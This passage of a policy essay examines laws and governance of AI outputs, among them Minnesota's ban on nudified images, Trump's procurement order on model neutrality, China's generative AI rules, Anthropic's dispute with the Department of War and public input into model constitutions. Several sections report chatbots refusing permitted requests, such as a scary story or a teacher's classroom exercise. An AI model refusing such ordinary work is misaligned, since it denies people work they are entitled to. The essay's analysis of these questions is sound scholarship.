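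Minnesota mainly argues that the law exempts satire because the result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. That reads too much into the statute, whose test is whether a viewer would believe that the body part belongs to the person, not whether the scene happened. Viewers might all understand that a senator never fought a bear and still assume that the bare chest in the picture is his. Minnesota also argues that the satirist can make the picture by hand in Photoshop. That helps its case under intermediate scrutiny, where courts consider whether people have other ways to communicate. It matters less under strict scrutiny, and the option is of little use to satirists who don't know Photoshop.

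The lack of a consent exception is even harder to defend. A woman might want to alter a photo of herself. Minnesota replies that she could take a nude photo instead. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the state needs to stop her from using software. A better reply would be that a service can't verify consent. A man who uploads a photo of his colleague can tick a box saying that she agreed, and RAINN cites a study in which fewer than half of nudify apps asked about consent.

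xAI's most persuasive objection concerns strict liability. Like the bookseller in *Smith v. California*, a company that owes up to $500,000 for a picture it tried to prevent has a reason to block anything close to the line. There is already a little evidence of this. According to Ticong, xAI reported that its moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota users had risen by more than 10 per cent. The figure comes from xAI and doesn't show how many of the extra prompts were innocent, but the direction is what *Smith* would predict.

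Minnesota answers that xAI is not an innocent bookseller. xAI says that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children. xAI sees these numbers as evidence that it enforces its rules, while Minnesota sees them as evidence that the company can count the abuse but hasn't stopped it. Both readings are fair, but neither explains why a company with excellent guardrails should be as liable as one with none.

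Under strict scrutiny, Minnesota must also show that no less restrictive law would work as well. xAI points to the state's existing deepfake law and to the federal Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove such images on request. Minnesota has the better argument here, because those laws help only after somebody has found the picture, and more than half of victims don't know who made it.

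Texas is a harder comparison for Minnesota because its law also targets websites and apps. Levy and Ortutay report that the owner of a website or app there is liable for a nudified image if the owner knew that its subject had not consented, or failed to take it down promptly when told. Minnesota would need evidence that the Texas law protects people less well than its own. It probably does, since a company can avoid knowing whether the subject consented.

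xAI could still lose. It has brought a facial challenge, so under *Moody* it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The law has a great many legitimate applications, including to sexual images of real children and of women like Kelly. Minnesota says that xAI has offered only a few hypothetical satires and no figures on how much lawful expression the ban would stop. A court could accept most of xAI's criticisms and still leave the law standing, in which case companies would have to challenge particular penalties later. Agreeing with those criticisms doesn't require liking xAI. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) calls it reasonable to dislike both Musk and nudify apps, but also concludes that the law is not narrowly tailored.

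### Minors, therapists and elections

States have more power to restrict speech when the material is sexual and the audience is underage. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Minors have no right to such material, so the Court treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. On this reasoning, a state could probably require a company to check users' ages before its chatbot writes explicit stories. Adults would have to prove their age but could still get the stories.

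*Paxton* doesn't support every rule that protects children from chatbots. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. These requirements add something to a conversation and leave most of what the chatbot says alone. A state that barred minors from companion chatbots altogether would cut them off from a great deal of speech they have a right to receive. The closer precedent for such a ban would be *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the video game case, which the state lost. Private lawsuits over teenagers' deaths raise the separate question of who pays for harm that has already happened.

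Bans on professional advice from AI are also difficult because they can restrict ordinary conversation. In 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. States have long decided who may practise as a therapist, and a chatbot's false claim to hold a licence is close to fraud. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection, although it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct that involves speech. Illinois could describe its law as regulating a service if it applied the law to a company that sells "AI therapy sessions". But if a state fined a company because its general chatbot talked to a widower about grief, it would be punishing a conversation that he could lawfully have with a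 neighbour. Lyons's tenant would have the same complaint about a ban on legal advice from AI, and she may not be able to afford a lawyer.

Election deepfake laws have had mixed results in court, and a law can survive a challenge without being held constitutional. Levy and Ortutay report that a court blocked California's law on First Amendment grounds, while Minnesota's had so far survived a challenge by Musk's company. Minnesota's law had also survived a separate challenge that reached the Eighth Circuit in February. According to Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026), the judges accepted that the politician who sued had standing but refused relief because of her delay, without holding that the law was constitutional.

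These laws are harder to defend than a nudification ban. US courts give speech about candidates their strongest protection, and they recognize no general exception for false statements. A fake video of a mayor taking a bribe may be defamatory, but a fake video of her singing badly is probably a joke, and an official has to tell them apart in the middle of a campaign. The public can also answer a false political video with a true one, whereas pointing out that a nude image of Kelly is fake doesn't undo the harm.

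xAI's suit against Colorado concerned outputs that feed into decisions. Colorado's 2024 AI law required companies to take reasonable care that systems used in areas such as hiring and lending did not cause "algorithmic discrimination". xAI argued that this would force developers to make their models express the state's opinions. The law gave that argument something to work with, because it exempted uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. On the other side, a score that ranks job applicants is closer to an act than to an opinion, and employers have never had a free speech right to discriminate in hiring.

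The suit is unlikely to settle the matter. Colorado had already repealed the law by July 2026, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), and courts normally dismiss challenges to repealed laws as moot. The repeal frees xAI from the law, but it is not a judicial finding that the law violated the First Amendment.

### Grok in Britain and the European Union

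In January 2026, European regulators, who are not bound by the First Amendment, opened investigations into X over the same images. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, acted under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission acted under the Digital Services Act. Both laws require large platforms to assess and reduce the risk of spreading illegal material, and they allow fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover in Britain and 6 per cent in the EU.

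Neither regulator had to decide whether an AI-generated image is anyone's speech. The European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but lets states restrict it where necessary to protect other people's rights and reputations. This test resembles the one in Article 19, and a ban on sexual images of real people who did not consent should pass it quite easily. A ban that also covered a picture of someone's grandfather on the beach would have to be proportionate, so xAI's complaints about Minnesota's drafting would still matter in Europe.

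The European laws also judge a company by its precautions rather than by each image, so a platform that has taken reasonable steps may comply even if a few images get through. This is roughly the protection xAI says it lacks in Minnesota, though it would presumably dispute whether its own steps were reasonable.

Other legal obstacles remained even without the constitutional one. Ofcom could investigate X, where people shared the images, but said it could not investigate xAI's separate Grok service for creating them, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover every chatbot. Parliament passed the Act in 2023 mainly with social media and search engines in mind. Victims have also gone to court. Minnesota's brief mentions a British MP, previously critical of Musk, who sued xAI over fake images that Grok's users made of her.

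### Drafting a law that could survive

Minnesota could make its ban much easier to defend and still protect Kelly. It could drop thighs and men's chests from the definition, or cover them only in sexual images. It could exempt pictures whose subject can be shown to have agreed, and realistic satire that doesn't sexualise anyone. It could also excuse a company that tests its guardrails, fixes the failures it finds and removes images promptly.

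Each change has a drawback. With a consent exception, abusers could falsely claim that the person depicted had agreed. With a safe harbour for careful companies, if a man gets round a good filter, the woman in the picture can sue only him, and only if she can find out who he is. Legislators might reasonably decide that a company earning money from an image generator should bear that loss instead. They could then keep strict liability for compensating victims but require proof of knowledge or carelessness before the state collects a penalty. A company would pay for the harm it caused without facing a $50 billion bill for failures it had tried to prevent.

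A nudification ban is easier to defend than most output laws because the injury falls on an identifiable person who didn't choose to take part, and an official can usually recognise it by looking at one picture. A narrow ban on pathogen instructions has no such victim until someone uses them, but the possible harm is so grave that a court may accept a rule based on risk. A law against "harmful misinformation" involves neither a clear victim nor a harm that grave, and it would let officials decide what is true.

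The state should also be able to show that the limit works. Minnesota has a good case here, because xAI says it can turn the feature off. But that argument applies to hosted services, and the law would do little to stop someone who runs an image model privately. A ban can be constitutional without stopping every offender, but the more easily abusers can switch to other tools, the harder it is to justify the law's burden on everyone else.

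## The case for government rules on political content

A slanted answer about tax policy has no easily identifiable victim, unlike a nudified photo of a woman, but some governments have a serious reason for wanting a say in it. People usually know a newspaper's politics before they buy it, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a tax cut would pay for itself gets one confident answer, can't easily tell whether it leans, and may be getting the same slant as hundreds of millions of others. However, a government takes a side in most political arguments, so it will be tempted to have answers changed just because it dislikes them.

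### What the US government will buy

In *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order signed that July, President Trump argued that Americans will rely on AI to learn and get information, and that ideology built into a model distorts its answers. He cited an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and a model that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. Whatever its staff think of Trump, an agency that asks for a picture of the Founding Fathers has good reason to want an accurate one.

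Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality, which means a model should be a nonpartisan tool. Its developer should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

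Trump based the order on the government's position as a customer. He wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market, but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. A company with no federal business can ignore the order.

That December, White House budget director Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply it. Agencies must ask a vendor for the model's acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested it, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. They can also ask about the model's standing instructions, what its filters block, its scores on tests of political bias, and whether the developer changed anything to satisfy a foreign government. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation,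 the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless Vought's office extends it.

For vendors, compliance is therefore mostly paperwork. Vought set no test that a model must pass and no score that counts as neutral. Hickok (2026) criticises him for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for applying weak scrutiny to existing contracts. Trump had also told the budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle through disclosure, so a company that already publishes its model's rules, as OpenAI does, has done much of what compliance requires. Read literally, the order might even allow a slant that the developer openly admits.

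The order is less even-handed than its second principle. The only dogma Trump names is diversity, equity and inclusion, which he defines to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A vendor can easily guess from this which answers will cause trouble. Vought's version of the principle drops the words "such as DEI", which makes it fairer on its face, but agencies still have to follow the order.

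### Core socialist values as an entry test

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such services to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", a list of twelve that includes democracy, freedom, patriotism and the rule of law. They must also prevent content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The same article forbids obscenity and ethnic hatred, and other provisions protect privacy and minors. These parts of the Measures would be popular in most countries.

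The Chinese government justifies the political parts of its rules as a matter of national security. It argues that a service that reaches hundreds of millions of people can spread rumours or set off unrest, and that the company that profits from the service should answer for its output, as Chinese publishers and social media platforms already do. Readers will find this consistent if they accept that the state should guide public opinion, but not if they believe the reverse.

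The twelve values give an engineer very little guidance, so enforcement depends on testing. A service that could influence public opinion has to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers it sampled had to be acceptable. It also needed at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of those it was asked. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 builds on the 2024 standard.

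The 2024 standard also required at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse, on subjects including China's political system and history, and allowed it to refuse no more than 5 per cent. To pass, a model therefore had to discuss China's political system rather than avoid it, and give answers the authorities would accept. In American terms, the Chinese government both censors speech and compels it. Once a service is running, a provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

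### Two ways to be neutral

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether immigrants in the United States commit more crime than people born there. Under one reasonable definition of neutrality, a model should apply the same standard of evidence to every claim and report the result, whichever party it helps. Such a model would answer roughly "no", because most studies find that immigrants are less likely to be in prison than people born in the country, though there is less data on those without legal status.

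Another reasonable definition is that a model should present each major side of a political dispute equally well. By that definition, the chatbot should present the studies, then explain with equal care the views of people who distrust the data or who argue that stricter enforcement would have prevented any crime by someone in the country illegally. A supporter of tighter borders may find the first answer partisan because it ends with the other party's conclusion, while a criminologist may find the second misleading because it makes lopsided evidence look evenly balanced.

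Trump's order calls for both kinds of neutrality without ranking them. The truth-seeking principle favours the first answer, while the call for "nonpartisan tools" could favour the second. Testing doesn't resolve this. Vought mentions tests that use pairs of prompts. A tester might request one essay arguing that immigration raises crime and another arguing that it lowers crime. If the second essay is more persuasive, the model may be biased, or it may have had better evidence for that side. Researchers who measure political slant across many models face the same problem.

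A sensible compromise is to follow the evidence on facts and give a balanced account of values, as many newspapers try to do. But somebody has to decide which questions are factual, and that decision can be as political as the answer. For example, Trump treats systemic racism as an ideological concept, whereas many sociologists treat it as something they can measure. A regulator that sorts the questions badly imposes its mistake on everyone, rather than just getting a poor product as a customer would.

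### A customer and a sovereign

US law gives a government much more freedom when it buys than when it regulates. The tax authority can require a chatbot on its website not to argue for or against a tax cut, just as it can keep such arguments out of its leaflets. If Congress imposed the same rule on every chatbot, the result would resemble Brown's second imaginary law, which required diverse viewpoints. *Moody* counts heavily against such a law, at least if courts treat a developer as an editor.

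The government must respect the First Amendment even when it is a customer. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a county could not end a rubbish collector's contract merely to punish him for criticising its officials. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could choose what to fund, but it couldn't use the funding to control what the groups said outside the programme.

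The second case could limit Trump's order. Developers often sell essentially the same model to everyone, so an agency that demanded changes to a model's training might also change the answers the public gets. A vendor can avoid this by making a separate government version or giving the agency's copy its own standing instructions. Courts would probably uphold a contract that a vendor can satisfy this way. They should be more suspicious of an agency that refuses to buy a neutral product because the company sells other people one that isn't neutral.

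In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that chatbots asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism had put Trump last. He demanded internal records about how the companies shape their models' answers, raised the possibility of consumer fraud, and suggested that the companies might lose a federal immunity that protects websites from some lawsuits.

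Bailey's best argument is that a company which advertises an objective chatbot and secretly trains it to disparage one politician is deceiving its customers. But a low ranking isn't evidence of such training. Ranking presidents is a matter of opinion, the user asked for one, and a model could put any of the five last without anyone planning it. Bailey was also using the state's power to investigate, and an investigation can be costly for a company even if no case follows. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a similar demand by the Texas attorney general against Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

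Missouri had taken the opposite side in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), when it accused federal officials of pressing social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because neither the states nor the users who sued could show that the officials were likely to cause them further harm. Chatbot users would have the same difficulty. If a company softened an answer about Trump after a letter like Bailey's, a user would have to discover the change and prove what caused it.

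### Anthropic and the Department of War

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War shows how far a government can go when it dislikes a developer's limits, although it concerned military uses of Claude rather than the model's politics. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

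On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Two days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed in March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

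The Department had a real concern, because a military that builds its systems around a model depends on the company that trains the next version. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this dependence creates when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

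Anthropic claimed that the government was retaliating against it for its speech. To win, it had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way regardless of the speech. A contract term is a weak basis for such a claim. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing the Department's terms was not speech, but that Anthropic could still succeed if officials were punishing it for what it had said elsewhere.

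On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on this claim. She relied partly on a memo by Emil Michael, a senior Department official, who cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason it had become a greater risk. The disputed restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that the Department could choose another vendor, but found that it had gone much further to make an example of a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

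A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other statute 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but held that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential. The judges also read this statute more broadly than the one before Lin. In their view, a company can be a supply chain risk because of what it does to its product, even if its intentions are good.

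The courts were reviewing different measures, so both results can stand, but they disagree about the motive. The strongest evidence for the D.C. Circuit's view is Hegseth's ultimatum, which he tied to the contract and delivered before Amodei's public refusal. Lin answers that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news. The breadth of the February orders also supports her, since the Department could protect its weapons systems from Claude without forbidding a boot supplier to use it for invoices.

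The D.C. Circuit's approach gives developers little protection if an official can describe a punishment as a response to their terms. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's broad reading of the statute could also cover limits on political content. If a developer trains each new version of its model to refuse to write partisan propaganda, and the military wants propaganda for a foreign campaign, the developer might not be protected even if it has good reasons for refusing. The statute still requires a risk to national security, so officials could not use it against every answer they dislike.

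Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Anthropic's exclusion from the Department's supply chain remains in force.

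### Are the American and Chinese approaches alike?

Trump's order works very differently from China's rules, but critics sometimes compare the two. In both countries, officials treat a model's politics as something the state may inspect, ask about the model's training and filters, and describe their aim partly as accuracy. The U.S. federal government is also a large enough customer to influence models that everyone uses.

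| | Trump's order and Vought's guidance | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Vendors that sell language models to federal agencies | Anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| What they must do | Pursue accuracy, and avoid or disclose built-in partisan judgments | Uphold core socialist values and block prohibited political content |
| How officials check | Agencies review vendors' documents and users' complaints | The regulator requires a security assessment and a filing |
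| What a violation can cost | The contract, plus the cost of removing the model | Fines or suspension of the service |
| What a court can do | Block a contract term or an order that violates the First Amendment | Review a particular penalty, but not strike down the Measures for violating free speech |

A US company can give up its federal contracts and sell a chatbot that praises or condemns Trump, while a Chinese company cannot offer the public a chatbot that condemns Xi Jinping. The comparison between Trump's order and China's rules is therefore wrong, although critics can fairly complain of bias because DEI is the only dogma the order names.

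It better fits what officials did outside the order. Bailey was not acting as a customer when he threatened four companies over an opinion about a politician. Trump warned Anthropic of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful while agencies stopped using Claude. Lin's ruling shows that US courts can stop such threats, but only if a company is willing to sue the government. Anthropic was willing, at the risk of billions of dollars in revenue. If a company instead quietly retrains its model after a letter from an attorney general, courts have no case to review.

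## The case for public deliberation or independent oversight

A developer is accountable to its customers and investors, and many of the outputs a government would like to control are about the government itself. Some people conclude that neither should set a model's output limits alone. They hope that people who disagree about a rule will still accept it if it came from a fair procedure. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) takes this argument from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an attempt to consult the public and starts from the premise that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

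A developer can act on this in three main ways. It can ask the public and train its model on the answers, hold its own rules to human rights standards, or let an independent body review what it does.

### A constitution written by a thousand Americans

Huang and colleagues tried the first approach in a project run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. They used Constitutional AI, a training method based on a written list of principles. A model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones picked. The developer's staff normally choose the principles, but in this experiment 1,002 US adults chose them.

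The sample was representative of the country by age, gender, income and geography, but people could take part only if they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The researchers added this filter because their trial runs had attracted a lot of spam. They argued that it wouldn't bias the sample much, since most Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but the filter required much more than that.

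Participants used Polis, an online voting platform, to vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes they could add statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests for things a model couldn't do, such as reporting crimes, which left 275 statements.

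To choose among these, the researchers didn't simply count votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. It then estimated how likely a random member of each group was to agree with a statement, and multiplied the two probabilities:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

If 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller group agree with a statement, it has the support of about three quarters of all participants but scores only 0.38. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other would have narrowly failed. Participants did not vote on the cut-off. The researchers set it so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own constitution at the time.

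Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, producing 75 rules. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on these rules and another on Anthropic's constitution, keeping everything else the same.

About half of the concepts in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and less on free speech. Anthropic's list included an instruction to respect freedom of opinion and expression. One of the researchers' opening statements said that the AI should protect free speech and not engage in censorship, even when faced with offensive content, but the public's 75 rules include nothing like it. The closest is a rule favouring answers that go along with the conversation "without filter", and the list also has rules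 against promoting extreme beliefs and against being scary.

The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and human raters found them similarly helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less social bias on a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it said no and explained why, while the other model declined to take a view. But when they asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused and the other one wrote it. The researchers chose these prompts to bring out differences, so the answers show that public rules can change a model's behaviour, but not how often they do. *C3AI*, a paper on designing such constitutions, noted in 2025 that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

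*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a collective constitution is a kind of majority rule. That is partly unfair, because the scoring gives each of the two groups something close to a veto. But either group can use it to block permissive rules as well as restrictive ones, and it doesn't protect a minority whose members are scattered across both groups, as horror writers probably are.

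### Asking people to rank answers

OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States, to judge particular answers instead of general principles. They didn't have to read the Model Spec. Each participant was given between five and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and compared its rankings with the participants'.

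The participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, where people argue most about output limits. OpenAI admits that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The 80 per cent figure is therefore weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it seems, because the rankings of a model trained on human preferences will tend to match people's own, whatever the Spec contains.

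OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some of which a model drafted, and took them through internal review. OpenAI adopted some, including new wording on political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the announcement, OpenAI did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica. LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment model spec update* attributes the first decision to the risk of political messages targeted at individuals. On erotica, OpenAI pointed out that participants had judged each answer in isolation, without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot.

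Those are reasonable concerns, but they show that this was a consultation and that OpenAI kept the decision. OpenAI said that changes to rules higher in the hierarchy were less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the limits that users can't remove. OpenAI also didn't check with participants that the final proposals reflected what they had meant. A consultation can still put pressure on a company if outsiders can see what the company ignored, and OpenAI did publish the data. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still names collective alignment as a feedback mechanism the company is investing in.

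Neither exercise involved much deliberation. Participants voted or ranked answers on their own, whereas members of a citizens' assembly hear evidence and argue with each other before recommending anything. Huang and colleagues and OpenAI both suggest that future exercises should give people more chance to reflect. Until someone tries that, it is hard to know whether people would still want a rule against scary answers after hearing from a novelist.

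### One vague rule under Article 19

Human rights standards are meant to help a developer recognize when a popular rule goes too far, which a vote can't do. In *That Violates My Policies*, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, applied Article 19's tests of legality, legitimate aim and necessity to the rules of eight AI companies. One of Google's rules reads, "Do not engage in sexually explicit, violent, hateful, or harmful activities."

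Suppose a history teacher asks for a short speech in the style of a 1930s fascist so her class can analyze its rhetoric. She can't tell whether her request is "hateful" under Google's rule, because the rule doesn't specify whom it protects or what kind of hatred it covers. Google says it may make exceptions for educational purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm, but it doesn't say how it decides. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept a detailed public policy as the equivalent of a law for the legality test, but Google's rule is too vague to pass.

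Google's rule does no better on legitimate aim. Google may want to protect the rights of others, which Article 19 allows, but it doesn't say so, and the word "harmful" could serve almost any aim. The rule is also hard to call necessary, because Google could have its model write the speech and add notes on the speaker's techniques, which would restrict the teacher less than a refusal. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues give the company credit here for trying to reduce refusals of harmless requests. That is generous, since fewer refusals overall don't show that this rule goes no further than it needs to.

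A more precise rule might forbid text that urges violence or discrimination against people because of listed characteristics, and exempt fiction, teaching and journalism. The French company Mistral AI has part of such a rule in its usage policy, which lists eight characteristics, including religion, disability and caste. However, its terms of service contain a different list that ends in "etc."

Article 19 doesn't bind companies, but under the UN's guiding principles on business they should avoid infringing human rights. Google, Anthropic and Meta have publicly committed to respecting those rights. Irene Khan, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, argues that companies with rules based on these standards can better resist governments that want lawful speech removed. A company that received a letter like the Missouri attorney general's could point to a published standard instead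 of defending its own preferences.

But the standards suit posts better than chatbot answers. The UN's Rabat Plan of Action lists six things to consider before treating hateful speech as a crime: context, the speaker's status, intent, content and form, how far the speech spread, and how likely it was to cause harm. When the model writes the teacher's speech, only she sees it, and the model has little information about her beyond what she typed. A developer that followed the plan closely would let its model write nearly anything hateful and leave the law to deal with whoever posted it. That seems right for a classroom exercise, but less so for a request for a thousand abusive posts.

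### What an oversight board could review

Somebody also has to decide whether a rule meets these standards, and a company has an interest in approving its own. Meta created the Oversight Board to review its content decisions on its social media platforms. According to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), its 20 members make binding decisions on individual pieces of content. They can also recommend policy changes, which Meta has to answer but not accept. Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026) reports that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025.

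Two of the Board's members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), recommend its example to AI companies in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. Its co-chair Paolo Carozza has described "really preliminary" talks with some AI companies, according to *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. In July 2026, however, Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reported that no company besides Meta had publicly shown any interest. So far the Board's rulings on AI have mainly concerned what people post. In March 2026, for example, the Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* called on Meta to help users identify deceptive AI-generated content about armed conflicts.

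A board would find it harder to correct a model's wrongful refusals than Meta's wrongful removals. If Meta wrongly removes a post, the Board can order it restored, which undoes nearly all the harm to the author. If a model wrongly refuses the history teacher's request, a ruling months later comes too late for her lesson. It may not help the next teacher either, because she will word her request differently and may be using a newer model. A board also couldn't review all the cases. A chatbot that gave a billion answers a day and wrongly refused one request in a thousand would make a million such mistakes every day.

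A board could still use single cases to examine a rule. After hearing the teacher's complaint, it could decide that the model should imitate extremist writing for educational use, and draw up several hundred varied requests to test whether it does. The developer would have to run the test before each release and publish the results. The Board already has some of the skills for this. For its July 2026 study, it sent prompts to several companies' models to see whether they would criticise governments. But under its present powers, only its ruling on the teacher's request would be binding, and the test would be a recommendation.

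An oversight board would also need access that outside researchers don't have, including to unreleased models and records of what filters block. Those records are sensitive because people tell chatbots things they would never post, so the board might have to rely on users who choose to submit their conversations. That would work for complaints about refusals. But someone harmed by an answer the model should have refused, such as a woman depicted in a fake nude, may never see the conversation that produced it, so the board should also hear complaints from people who aren't customers.

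Even a well-designed board depends on the company that accepts its authority. Meta has some control over whether the Oversight Board may work for anyone else, and a developer that disliked its board's rulings could try to narrow what the board may review. A legislature could require independent review, but if the reviewers could order changes to lawful answers, US courts might treat that as the government overriding a developer's editorial judgment.

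### What if the public wants less speech?

Giving the public more say assumes that people want chatbots to be reasonably free, but a survey reported in *Who in The World Supports Free Speech?* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. YouGov and its partners questioned people in 33 countries in October 2024, about 52,000 of them according to a FIRE podcast. Majorities in every country supported free speech in general. But in FIRE's *People want AI regulation*, Mchangama writes that fewer than half in every country supported AI generating some kinds of content that most democracies protect, such as content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Support for political deepfakes didn't exceed 38 per cent in any country.

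People seem to judge the same content more harshly when a machine makes it. Mchangama told the journalist Latham that most Americans would allow people to insult the flag, but far fewer would allow AI-generated content that does so. Reason's *Survey* puts US tolerance of sensitive AI content, such as deepfakes of politicians, at 21.5 per cent and support for government regulation of AI-generated speech at 53 per cent. Mchangama directs The Future of Free Speech, which commissioned the survey and campaigns for fewer restrictions, so it had no motive to exaggerate these results.

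If developers simply followed such majorities, the satirist who wants a joke about a religion would probably be worse off than under many companies' current rules. The exclusion of the free speech statement from the public's constitution suggests the same.

However, the survey doesn't show that public input will always narrow what models generate. People's answers depend heavily on the question. In a Morning Consult survey for FIRE, 60 per cent of US voters called AI-generated content a greater threat to elections than government regulation of it. In a May 2025 poll for the same group, 47 per cent of respondents prioritised free speech in politics, even if that meant tolerating some deception, while 41 per cent prioritised protection from misinformation. Sixty-nine per cent were also at least moderately concerned that a government might use AI rules to silence criticism of officials.

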